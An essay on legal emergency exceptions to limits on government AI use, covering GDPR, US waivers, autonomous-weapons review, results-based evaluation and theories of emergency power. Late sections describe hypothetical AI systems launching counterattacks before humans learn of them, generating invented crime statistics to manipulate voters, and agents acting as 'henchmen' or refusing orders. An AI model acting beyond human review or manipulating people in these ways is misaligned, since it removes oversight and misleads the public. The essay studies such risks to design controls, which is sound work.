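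A government rarely needs Article 23 of the GDPR just to automate a decision, because Article 22 already lets national law authorise that with suitable safeguards. It might need Article 23 to restrict other rights, for example by delaying a patient's access to information about how an automated system ranked her. Article 23 doesn't require an emergency or an end date, though a restriction that outlasted its purpose would be hard to defend as necessary. Hungary's government restricted several GDPR rights by decree during the COVID-19 pandemic.

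### Waivers in the United States

American agencies can excuse themselves from most of the federal rules on AI. The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum by OMB director Russell Vought, known as M-25-21. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test the system, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a chance to appeal.

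An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must first assess the risks and determine in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, publish a summary where the law allows, and certify every year that the waiver is still justified. The officer can't delegate these decisions to someone more junior.

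Requiring a written reason from a named official is a safeguard, but that official is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Nobody outside the agency ever has to approve the waiver, and the official can renew it every year without limit. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person who lost the chance to appeal because of a waiver could not sue based on the memorandum alone.

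The waiver can also remove human oversight, which Article 46 can't do. This makes sense in some situations, such as the memorandum's example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm and can't wait for a person's approval. But the test for a waiver is much wider than that example.

The Pentagon has a rule for a more dangerous role, the use of force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military deploys them. The exemptions include supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles too numerous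 or too fast for a person to target one by one.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists January 2023 as the directive's latest update, so the waiver was available in March 2026. The department's duties to test the weapon and review its legality are separate from the senior review. As with Article 46, the waiver mostly removes an approval step and leaves the underlying standards in place.

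Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. The phrase "urgent military need" does sound broad for a department that fights wars, and the directive leaves the judgement to the department's own second-in-command. Congress has since added an outside check through the defence act for 2026, which requires the department to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the notice must describe the weapon, explain the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last.

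### The scarce drug under two exceptions

Suppose the epidemic arrives in January 2028, after the AI Act's requirements for listed uses have taken effect. A European health ministry buys a new AI system to rank patients for the antiviral. The system would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes emergency patient triage. The developer hasn't finished the conformity assessment.

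On 3 January the ministry asks the market surveillance authority for early approval, and argues that patients will die during the delay. The authority reviews the evidence for a week. It finds that doctors can understand the rankings and override them, and that the system meets the other requirements. On 10 January it approves the system and informs the Commission and the other member states, who have until 25 January to object. The hospitals can use the rankings in the meantime.

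The ministry couldn't have used the faster route, which is only for police and civil protection authorities. (If the software counted as a medical device, the ministry would have to use the exception in medical device law instead.) The approval also wouldn't let the ministry remove doctors from the decision. Because the ranking uses health data, the GDPR would require a special law to remove them. Parliament could have passed that law in advance, with a two-month limit. Without it, the ministry must find enough doctors or wait for parliament.

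Now suppose the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, wants the same system. AI that is a principal basis for treatment decisions is presumed to be high-impact, so the department must normally complete an impact assessment and provide human oversight and appeals. On Monday, its chief AI officer waives these steps, determining in writing that they would delay treatment and lead to deaths. The hospitals start using the system on Tuesday, without a doctor reviewing each ranking. OMB may not hear about the waiver until February, and the officer doesn't have to certify it again until the following January.

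The American waiver would probably save more patients in the first week if the system worked well. If the system had a serious fault, such as ranking patients lower because their old records were incomplete, the European procedure would be more likely to catch it, because a regulator would have examined the system and doctors would still make the decisions. Neither exception would help patients who had already missed their dose. The waiver covers only the memorandum's requirements, so the American department would still have to obey discrimination law and the ordinary duty to give reasons.

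A legislature could combine the advantages of both by letting the ministry start using the system at once, requiring an outside regulator to rule within three days, and ending the permission after two months unless parliament renewed it. The ministry could also have the system tested before an epidemic, which would remove much of the need for an exception.

### When exceptions become routine

The most common objection to written exceptions is that governments get used to them. Ackerman, too, warns that emergency measures tend to last well beyond the need for them. He expects his scheme to work only where attacks are occasional, and he doubts that any legal design would protect civil liberties if attacks came one after another for years.

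AI exceptions could become routine even without a long emergency, because officials can gradually apply their wording to ordinary problems. The US Agriculture Department official who blamed staff cuts for the loss of human involvement was describing an everyday shortage. Another agency with too few caseworkers could argue, perhaps correctly, that human review had become an unacceptable impediment to its critical operations. But a waiver on those grounds would last as long as the shortage, and it would give the agency less reason to hire.

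Two other law professors, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, took this danger so seriously that they suggested officials should sometimes break the law openly instead. The officials would need the public to forgive them, and the law would contain no exception for others to exploit. Ackerman replies that leaders who make a virtue of lawbreaking during a panic may not stop, and may stir up more panic to keep going.

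Good drafting can answer part of the objection. Exceptions are less likely to become routine if an outsider must approve them quickly and they expire unless a larger majority votes to renew them each time. The EU's exception for live facial recognition requires quick outside approval but not larger majorities for renewal. The American waiver for high-impact AI requires neither, so the objection is much stronger against it. Even strict conditions won't keep an exception rare if the situations it covers are common, as missing people and terrorist threats are in a large country.

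It can also be hard to tell whether an exception has become routine. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review for autonomous weapons, which had existed since 2012. This could mean that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review, or that the department had granted waivers to those that did (Breaking Defense, 2023). The notices to Congress should settle the question for new weapons, at least for the defence committee members who receive them.

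## The case for judging AI roles by results instead of fixed limits

People who would judge AI roles by results would generally let an AI system do a job if it does it better than the officials it would replace. They reject the assumption, behind both fixed limits and written exceptions, that a human decision is the safe default.

### Comparing AI systems with officials

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Alicia Lai, a lawyer, make this case in detail for government agencies in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022). They start with how often officials make mistakes. Tired people forget things, and most people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Working in groups can make this worse, because members suppress their doubts to reach agreement. Judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and a disability claim can depend heavily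 on which official decides it.

Evidence that an AI system makes mistakes or is biased is therefore not enough to rule it out. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse eight claims in every hundred and a system would wrongly refuse five. Keeping the caseworkers means three more people in every hundred are denied money they are owed. Coglianese and Lai add that an agency can correct one system more easily than it can retrain thousands of officials, although a fault in that system affects everyone at once.

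They cite research suggesting that machine learning could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no rise in crime, and could help water pollution inspectors find up to 600% more violators. Both figures are estimates of what would happen if agencies adopted the tools. Speed also matters. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), their short version of the argument in The Regulatory Review, mentions the American tax agency's backlog of as many as 35 million returns, which the agency planned to tackle by hiring up to 10,000 people.

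Their test applies only if the agency has the money and expertise to run the system, a goal precise enough to express mathematically, and plenty of data from cases that resemble the ones the system will handle. Officials should then compare the system with current practice on accuracy, speed and cost, and on its effects on the people involved and on everyone else. The postal service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for big savings, but a regulator looking for dangers on oil rigs should not make the same trade.

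According to *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, a summary of Coglianese and Lai's longer article, the two prefer a checklist of such criteria to a single cost-benefit calculation. A checklist is practical, but it lets officials choose how much weight to give each item, so two honest agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

Coglianese and Lai see no general obstacle in American constitutional law to agencies using AI. To decide what procedure a person is owed, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Coglianese and Lai think a system that made fewer mistakes at lower cost would easily pass this test, and that courts might eventually require agencies to use one.

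### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call this test a standard rather than a rule. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h or Delaware's requirement that every company director be a human being, settles in advance what people may do. A standard leaves someone to judge the conduct in its circumstances, as with a duty to drive with reasonable care or an instruction to use an AI system only if it does better than the staff.

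Fixed rules are easy to follow and hard to argue with, but they forbid some harmless things and allow some harmful ones. This problem gets worse when technology changes quickly. Suppose that in 2015 a legislature barred translation software from asylum interviews because it made too many errors. Applicants might still be waiting months for an interpreter today, long after the software had become good enough. A standard that allowed any software at least as accurate as the available interpreters would have let the improved software in without a new vote. It would also bar any later version that was less accurate than the interpreters.

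The drawback is that somebody has to apply the standard every time. An agency may not know whether its evidence was good enough until a court rules. If the supplier replaces its model every few months, a careful evaluation may describe a version no longer in use.

Standards may also work badly under pressure. In *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, Posner reports the law professor Stephen Holmes's argument that an executive bound by rules makes better choices in a crisis than one that isn't. Posner says critics like Holmes compare a national emergency to a hospital emergency room, where staff follow a protocol. The comparison works best for emergencies that recur, such as cardiac arrest, because doctors write the protocol after seeing thousands of cases. Nobody has that much experience with new pandemics. Holmes's argument is still a problem for Coglianese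 and Lai, because the officials who judge whether an AI system performs better than the staff are as tired and biased as any others, and probably more so in an emergency. Coglianese and Lai do acknowledge that these failings also affect decisions about automation.

### When delay costs lives

The argument for flexibility is strongest when delay causes deaths. In the earlier example of the scarce antiviral, the AI ranking would save 200 extra patients. If hospitals use up the supply evenly over ten weeks, about 20 more patients would die for each week without the ranking. A four-month impact assessment would finish after the supply had run out.

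The best-known argument for letting the executive decide in such conditions comes from a book about terrorism, not AI. In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that governments should have wide latitude in emergencies and that judges should not second-guess security policy. They start from a trade-off between security and liberty. Sometimes a government can improve both, as when an airport moves a badly placed scanner and catches more weapons with shorter queues. Once officials have made every such improvement, they can increase security only by reducing liberty, and vice versa. Posner and Vermeule call the set of positions where this is true the security–liberty frontier.

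They assume that a well-functioning government is already on this frontier when an emergency begins. An attack makes extra security more valuable, so the government trades some liberty for it and reverses the trade when the danger passes. A court has less information and expertise than the government, so it has no reason to expect to choose better. In extracts published in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they conclude that judges should accept any emergency measure that has a rational basis, which in practice means almost all of them.

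Critics commonly object that frightened governments overreact. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also overcome inertia, and that judges get frightened too. Critics also worry that majorities will sacrifice the liberties of minorities, but Posner and Vermeule argue that a self-interested majority could equally demand too much liberty. They also deny the historical claim that emergency measures tend to outlast emergencies.

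Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, also observes that agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that judges miss system-wide faults because they see only occasional cases and focus on individual errors, and that legislators struggle to specify effective safeguards in advance. Haim puts more faith in agencies' internal controls.

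But an agency that knows more may not want what the public wants. Caputo treats this as a separate problem, which administrative law handles by limiting what agencies may do and by requiring reasons, a record of the evidence and public participation. The extreme deference that Posner and Vermeule favour would remove much of this protection. Huq (2007) points out in *Foolish Deference* that the Bush administration, which wanted courts and Congress to play a smaller role, had an interest in presenting the fight against terrorism as a continuous crisis.

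The two arguments for flexibility are also hard to combine. Posner and Vermeule define a well-functioning government as one that makes no systematic errors of judgement and is as willing to restore liberty as to restrict it. Coglianese and Lai start from the premise that officials make systematic errors all the time. Posner and Vermeule can reasonably reply that judges make them too, so a flawed government may still choose better than a flawed court. But the case for deference then depends on a judgement about which institution is less flawed.

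A second difficulty is that Coglianese and Lai want proof that the system outperforms the staff, and such proof is hardest to get in an emergency. A triage system trained on influenza patients may rank people badly when a new virus kills in a different way, and many of the prediction models researchers rushed out for COVID-19 turned out to be unreliable. Coglianese and Lai recognise this danger, citing an economic forecasting model that fails in an unprecedented recession. They add that human judgement also gets worse in strange conditions, so the system should still be compared with the staff. They are right, but nobody may know the result of that comparison for the first few weeks.

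### What hurricane forecasts show

The US National Hurricane Center has better evidence on this question than almost any other public body. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict where the storm's centre will be at set times over the next five days. After the season, they reconstruct the storm's actual path and measure how far off each prediction was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average error for the Atlantic in 2025 as 20 nautical miles at twelve hours and 162 at five days.

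The centre also compares its errors with those of a simple model that uses no information about the current state of the atmosphere. If *e* is the forecast's average error and *b* is the simple model's, the forecast's skill is 100 × (*b* − *e*) / *b*. The official two-day forecasts had a skill of 72%, so their error was 28% of the simple model's. The comparison adjusts for differences between seasons, since some storms are easier to predict than others.

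Google DeepMind's AI model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead in 2025. It did much better in 2026, when its track forecasts up to 6 September beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It was still ahead in mid-October, after Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. Lowry adds in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that, three days in advance, the AI model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main conventional models were at least a day late and too far west. The Atlantic had only one hurricane that season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the 2026 result probably depends heavily on Pacific storms.

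Neither a ban on AI nor blanket permission would have suited these models. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well but did worse on strength than a simple guess from past storms. The hurricane centre can cope with this uneven accuracy because HCCA, one of its main tools, blends models and weights each by its past performance. Coglianese and Lai recommend roughly the same test.

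People still issue the forecasts. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations, told AFP that a single model can change a storm's predicted path wildly from one run to the next, so specialists decide which models to trust and how to blend them. They also use live data from aircraft and satellites, he said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model was more accurate overall, but its predicted path jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, Lowry writes, because an evacuation is hard to organise around a forecast that keeps changing.

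The model did better on the measure that is easiest to calculate, but the forecasters may still have produced the more useful forecast. To judge between them by results, someone would have to decide how many miles of extra error to accept for a steadier forecast. The model also only advises officials, so its record is good evidence that AI can improve the information they act on, but much weaker evidence that AI should order an evacuation.

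### Why decisions about rights are harder to score

A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, so anyone can check it within five days. Bail decisions are harder to check, because when a judge jails a man before trial, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. Any estimate of how an algorithm would perform, including the 42% figure, therefore has to infer what jailed people would have done. Researchers can reduce the guesswork by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but they can't eliminate it.

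An asylum claim may never have an outcome to check. If a woman is refused and sent home, and nothing happens to her, her fear may still have been well founded.

People also disagree about what the right result is. Suppose one course of the antiviral is left. It would raise an 80-year-old woman's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, and she could expect six more years if she survived. It would raise a 30-year-old man's chance by 20 points, and he could expect fifty. A system set to save the most lives would give the drug to her, but one set to save the most years of life would give it to him, because his expected gain is ten years and hers is less than two. Both systems could predict perfectly, so testing their accuracy can't settle which one to use.

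*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them at forecasting or at pursuing "a specified goal". The antiviral example shows how much the outcome depends on who specifies that goal. Coglianese and Lai accept that an agency needs guidance from statute and the public before it makes such trade-offs. Judging AI roles by results therefore still requires some law made in advance, at least to define a good result.

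Solove and Matsumi reject the argument from human failings, but they also think it is far too optimistic to claim that humans and machines make better decisions about people when they work together. Experiments on people working with AI can test that claim, at least for accuracy, but they can't show whether a claimant who was wrongly refused a benefit was also entitled to have someone listen to her.

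### A break-even calculation

For an emergency exception, the dispute about results comes down to how often a government would misuse it and how much harm that would do. Let *q* be the chance that a government which invokes the exception is misusing it, *G* the gain in a real emergency, and *L* the loss from misuse. The exception pays if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

The numbers below are invented for illustration. A ministry might misuse AI triage to favour its supporters' districts, while misuse of AI soldiers might lead to a coup followed by a civil war.

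| | AI triage | AI soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, lives saved in a real emergency | 200 | 1,000 |
| *L*, lives lost through misuse | 300 | 100,000 |
| *q*, chance of misuse | 10% | 2% |
| Expected gain, (1 − *q*) × *G* | 180 | 980 |
| Expected loss, *q* × *L* | 30 | 2,000 |
| Does the exception pay? | Yes | No |
| Highest *q* at which it breaks even | 40% | About 1% |

The exception for soldiers would save five times as many people in a real emergency as the one for triage, and the government is five times less likely to misuse it. It still fails because *L*, the number of lives lost if it is misused, is so much larger. Changing *q*, the chance of misuse, can reverse either result. If *q* were 50% for triage, the expected loss of 150 lives would exceed the expected gain of 100. If it were 0.5% for soldiers, the expected gain of 995 lives would exceed the expected loss of 500.

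Estimating *q* is the hard part. A legislature might be able to judge roughly whether its health ministry would abuse a triage exception two times in five, but it can't tell a 0.5% chance of a coup from a 2% chance, because no country has had the hundreds of comparable emergencies needed to measure the difference. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed limit where *L* is enormous, even for someone who cares only about results.

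*G* is also easy to exaggerate, because it should measure the gain over the best *lawful* alternative. If doctors using the AI ranking to make the decision themselves would save 180 of the 200 extra patients, letting the system decide alone gains only 20. With the same *q* and *L*, the expected gain is 18 lives and the expected loss is 30, so the exception is no longer worth making. It would be worthwhile again if there were too few doctors to decide.

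The formula treats every use as either entirely genuine or entirely abusive, and by counting only lives, it leaves out most of what a country loses in a coup. It also treats *q* as fixed, when quick outside approval or an expiry date might lower it. Posner and Vermeule would presumably put *q* low, since they think governments work no worse in emergencies than at other times, and people who fear coups would put it higher.

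### Who holds the data

Judging AI roles by results depends on reliable figures, and the body that claims good results usually controls those figures. A health ministry that has staked its reputation on AI triage decides which deaths count as deaths from the disease, which patients count as refused, and what outsiders may see. Without lying, it could report how many treated patients survived and omit those who died waiting.

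This problem is most serious for the emergency version of the argument. Posner and Vermeule want courts to defer because the government has information that judges lack, but a court without that information also can't tell whether the government is right. Haim's internal controls have a similar weakness because the people running them work for the agency they are checking. Even without an emergency, American agencies have left out required risk information for most of their deployed high-impact AI uses.

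Hurricane forecasting avoids most of these problems because outsiders can check the forecasts against the storms. The head of NOAA, the hurricane centre's parent agency, praised its "unparalleled forecasting skill" in November. But James Franklin, a former official at the centre, compiled the 2026 scores that showed Google's model ahead, and the centre had acknowledged a narrower defeat in its own report the year before.

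To bring other agencies closer to this, Coglianese and Lai suggest that an agency publish its validation data, consider outside audits, and run the system alongside its staff for a time before relying on it. Its contracts should let it disclose enough about the software, and it should keep checking the system while it still has the staff who could take the work back. This is advice to administrators, so an agency with something to hide can ignore it unless a legislature makes it compulsory.

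For the antiviral, a legislature could require the ministry to send every ranking, and the doctor's choice if there was one, to an independent statistics office the same day. The office could then match the rankings to death records itself. It would need to receive the refused patients' files from the first day, because if anyone had to ask for them later, the ministry would already know what they showed.

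## The case that legal limits cannot bind a government in an emergency

A law that requires a health ministry to hand over its AI rankings the same day is useful only if the ministry obeys it, and the same is true of fixed limits and written exceptions. Some legal theorists think a government in serious danger will obey such laws only when it is convenient. If they are right, the choice between these kinds of law is fairly unimportant.

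### Who decides on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave the classic version of this argument in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens by defining the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". He used "exception" to mean a danger to the state too severe for ordinary law to handle. Nobody can list every such danger in advance, or say what it will take to overcome it, so a constitution can at most name who may act. Somebody has to decide whether the danger has arrived and which laws to set aside. Schmitt thought that no rule could settle that decision, and that whoever made it held the real power in the state.

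Germany's constitution at the time let the president suspend basic rights and use the army if public order was seriously endangered. Parliament could require him to withdraw the measures, but he could dissolve parliament. Schmitt defended a broad reading of these powers. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and in 1934 defended Hitler's murder of political opponents. His record is a good reason to ask who benefits from the theory, but it doesn't refute the argument.

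Suppose a statute lets an AI system allocate drugs only in a "public health emergency". Someone has to decide whether a bad flu season counts. Schmitt would argue that banning this use even in emergencies wouldn't solve the problem, because a minister could decide that the country's survival required breaking the ban.

Schmitt was right that legislators can't foresee every emergency, but it doesn't follow that one person must decide when there is one, or that the decision must escape legal control. Under Bruce Ackerman's scheme, the executive decides at first, but extending the emergency requires rising majorities in the legislature, so a minority can eventually end it. A president who ignored their vote would still need soldiers, officials and banks to cooperate, and many of them look to the law to find out whose orders count. Schmitt's sovereign has the same difficulty, since a decision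 on the exception has no effect if nobody carries it out.

### Politics instead of law

Posner and Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* that judges *should* defer to the executive in emergencies. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they make the broader claim that, in practice, law does little to restrain a modern American president and most of the restraint comes from politics. Congress is slow, knows less than the executive, and tends to respond to a crisis by handing over broad powers. Judges get involved even later. Congress passed several laws in the 1970s, after Vietnam and Watergate, to control presidential wars and emergencies, but Posner and Vermeule think these largely failed.

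One of their main examples is the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, with a clause barring courts from reviewing its decisions. The House of Representatives voted down a longer bill and passed a revised one four days later. The Treasury soon used much of the money to buy shares in banks instead.

On this account, a president's main problem in a crisis is that voters can't see the evidence and don't know whether to trust him. He therefore has reasons to restrain himself visibly, such as by appointing people from the other party or letting an independent commission review his actions. The theory implies that a ministry will use AI triage if voters want it, whatever the statute says, and that if voters are horrified by AI soldiers, their opposition will constrain the government more than a legal ban would.

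The bank rescue doesn't fit this argument well. Although markets were falling every day, the Treasury waited for Congress to pass a law and accepted conditions it hadn't asked for. Richard Pildes, a law professor who reviewed the book in 2012, objected that obeying the law is one of the main ways a president shows good faith. This seems right, and it may matter more for AI than for banking, because most voters can't judge whether a triage model is sound but can understand a headline saying the ministry broke the law by using it.

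A much more plausible version of the claim that law can't bind a government is that a legal limit holds only while enough people are prepared to punish the government for breaking it. It is implausible that governments simply do as they like in a crisis.

### Legal black holes

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, gives the best-known reply to Schmitt in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He argues that law contains principles as well as detailed rules, and that principles, such as the requirement that officials act fairly and give reasons, apply even in situations that nobody predicted and the rules don't cover. A legislature that can't describe the next virus can still require the ministry to explain to someone independent why a patient was refused the drug.

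Dyzenhaus distinguishes two ways a legal system can fail to constrain a government in an emergency. A **legal black hole** is an area where the law leaves officials free to do as they like. A **grey hole** has some legal controls, but they are too weak to change what officials do. He thinks grey holes are worse, because they make lawless power look lawful.

The EU AI Act excludes national security systems, which leaves them close to a legal black hole under the Act, although other laws still apply. The American waiver for high-impact AI looks more like a grey hole, because an agency has to give written reasons but doesn't need outside approval.

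In a 2009 article, *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, Vermeule answered that no country can avoid such holes. The American statute on agency decisions exempts military authority exercised in the field in wartime. It also relies on flexible words such as "arbitrary", so a judge can demand much less of an agency in a crisis while appearing to apply the usual test. Dyzenhaus knows that judges often do this but thinks they are failing in their duty. He is also interested in new institutions that could do better, such as tribunals that can examine secret evidence.

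He makes a good case that law *could* govern an emergency. Vermeule replies mostly with claims about what judges actually do, which can only be tested against their record.

### Breaking the law in the open

Oren Gross shares some of Schmitt's pessimism but wants to keep the law intact. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposes that an official who sees no lawful way to prevent a disaster should break the law, admit it publicly and wait for the public's judgment. The legislature might pass an act protecting her from liability, or a jury might acquit her. She might instead lose her job, go to prison or have to pay damages. Gross wants her to be unsure which will happen, because an official who risks prison will break the law only if she believes she must.

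Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. While Congress was away, he blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money without authorisation. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them, which it largely did. The example is imperfect because Lincoln also claimed that the constitution gave him much of the power he had used.

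Suppose a minister breaks a ban on AI triage to distribute a scarce antiviral. She tells parliament the same day, publishes the rankings, and asks for forgiveness in the spring. Parliament will probably forgive her if the system has saved 200 people. But if it ranked some patients lower because their old records were incomplete, their families can sue her, and the law will support their claims. A written exception to the ban might have protected her from the start.

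Forgiving an official who broke the law in an emergency only works if she admits what she did, and emergencies give officials many excuses for secrecy. A government with a loyal majority can also forgive itself, particularly if the people it harmed are unpopular. Dyzenhaus worries that forgiveness would become routine, so that the law would remain formally in force but do little to constrain officials.

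AI makes Gross's proposal harder to rely on, because the risk of prison restrains officials but not AI agents. If agents do the work, only the few people giving the orders face that risk, and an American president can pardon most of them for federal crimes.

### What AI adds to emergency power

Rozenshtein (2025) argues in his October lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI will greatly expand presidential power, and part of his argument concerns emergencies. He is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to work on national security at the Justice Department.

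In his view, courts and Congress have done little to limit emergency powers. Those powers were limited mainly because wars and depressions were rare and eventually ended. AI could put the country under constant threat by letting hostile states and other attackers find weaknesses and automate attacks on a much larger scale. He imagines an AI-enabled attack on power grids, banks or water systems. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency statutes, and AI systems begin monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues and is ready for use in the next emergency.

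He mentions that more than 40 national emergencies were already in force, which complicates this account, because it suggests that American emergencies had stopped being temporary long before AI could have had much to do with it. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin make a similar point without relying on AI, arguing that many emergency powers have turned into "near-blank checks" over time, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). AI may therefore change what a president can do with an emergency more than how long the emergency lasts. Most of the existing declarations impose sanctions on particular foreigners, which is a much narrower use of power than monitoring everyone's bank transfers.

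Rozenshtein is more persuasive about speed. In another of his scenarios, a foreign military's AI probes the controls of the electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American military system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and estimates a 99.7% probability that it is preparation for an attack. In less than a second, the system selects a counterattack, under authority people had delegated to it. Three minutes after the probe, it has disabled foreign air defences. An officer learns of the counterattack at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and the leaders of Congress when it is on the news.

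Courts and legislatures couldn't review that counterattack in time, but they could have reviewed the delegation, which people wrote months earlier. A law could let the system block intruders by itself but require a person's order before it damages anything abroad. The main obstacle is secrecy, because Congress can't easily restrict a delegation it hasn't seen or assess a system that even its operators can't explain.

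The lecture also raises the possibility that the president's own AI systems will assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. This would not make the software sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because someone has to choose what it is set to detect and the level of confidence that triggers an alarm. Those choices could easily produce a permanent emergency. Suppose a system examines 100,000 suspicious probes a day, of which ten are real preparations for an attack. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others, it will raise about 110 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. A president who wanted to declare an emergency could cite an alarm from a very accurate system on any day.

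AI might also weaken the political restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on. Rozenshtein expects presidents to be able to flood social media with messages written for each voter. He imagines an Ohio parent receiving invented crime statistics while a law student next door reads about threats to due process. American law does not limit how much the government may say. Voters who believe different things about an emergency will find it hard to punish a government for abusing it. This part of the lecture is more speculative than the part about speed, because nobody knows how well such messages would persuade people who also hear from everyone else's AI systems.

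### Remedies he doubts

Rozenshtein says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies. He suggests that Congress could require its own approval before the executive uses very capable AI systems, end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and require explanations and a human decision in the most serious cases. But a president can veto such laws, and a majority large enough to override the veto is hard to imagine. The executive might also read the laws narrowly or ignore them, and the people making the decisions might approve whatever the system recommends.

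He would also like an inspector general for AI with access to classified systems, technical advisers for Congress and the courts, and audits of companies that sell AI to the government. But he worries that the agencies would win over their inspector, that secrecy rules would exempt the most important systems, and that judges would still defer even if they understood AI well.

The remedy he seems to care about most is for courts to reconsider the constitutional theory, now held by many American judges, that the president must control the whole executive branch. No president could fully control nearly three million employees, but AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could apply that president's preferences to every memo. He wants courts to accept that slow and independent officials protect the country from tyranny.

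These doubts are mostly about whether anyone would adopt or enforce the remedies, so they support a weaker conclusion than Schmitt's. Rozenshtein doesn't share Schmitt's fatalism. He points out that Congress restricted executive surveillance after Watergate, and that lawyers forced some limits on detention after the September 11 attacks. But in both cases the limits came after the abuse, and limits that late would help little against a system that can finish its work in three minutes.

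### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If review comes too late, the legal limit could be built into the AI system itself. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, obey their users only within the law and refuse orders that would break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. The paper contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which does whatever its user wants.

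Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into computer code, which works for a speed limit but not for a phrase like "unreasonable search". O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, so developers could train them to follow a broad body of existing law. Under their proposal, the law would also place duties directly on AI agents. This is in tension with the American state laws that deny AI personhood, although they think an agent can have duties without being a full legal person.

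Rozenshtein mentions the idea as one of his more ambitious remedies, but objects that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what "following the law" means. The problem is worst in an emergency, because a decree can change the law.

Suppose the police need a judge's warrant to search a home. On Tuesday the president issues an emergency decree suspending that requirement. On Wednesday the police tell an AI agent to organise searches of five hundred homes without warrants. The agent's response depends on how its developers have told it to identify the law.

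If the agent follows the most recent official text, it organises the searches. If it asks the government's lawyers, it probably does the same, since they will have drafted the decree. It might instead predict what the courts would decide, as a careful lawyer would, but there may be no similar case to go on, and the agent would be relying on its own guess about whether its government was acting lawfully. The developers could also give it a short list of protections that no decree can change. It would then refuse to organise the searches, even if the constitution allowed the decree and the searches were urgent.

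That last design is a fixed limit written into software, with the usual drawbacks of one. It also depends on who can edit the list. An executive that buys, runs and updates the agent can remove the protection on Tuesday night along with the warrant requirement. A legislature could give a court control over such changes, but it would need to do so well before the emergency. The answer to Schmitt's question about who decides on the exception would then depend partly on who can update the model.

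Law-following AI would probably be more useful against a government that breaks the law quietly. An official who wanted five hundred unlawful searches could no longer simply order them. The government would have to publish a decree authorizing them, which journalists could report and a court could strike down. Publishing the decree helps only if someone is able and willing to object.

The design also conflicts with Gross's proposal. A law-following system would refuse to help the minister who broke the triage ban openly and for good reasons, so she would need people to allocate the drug instead. Gross might not mind very much, since the minister would at least have to convince those people that breaking the law was justified.

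### Emergency powers over AI companies

Governments may also use emergency powers to stop AI systems, and American politicians have recently proposed several ways to do this. Kevin Frazier (2026) objects to this trend in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency happens.

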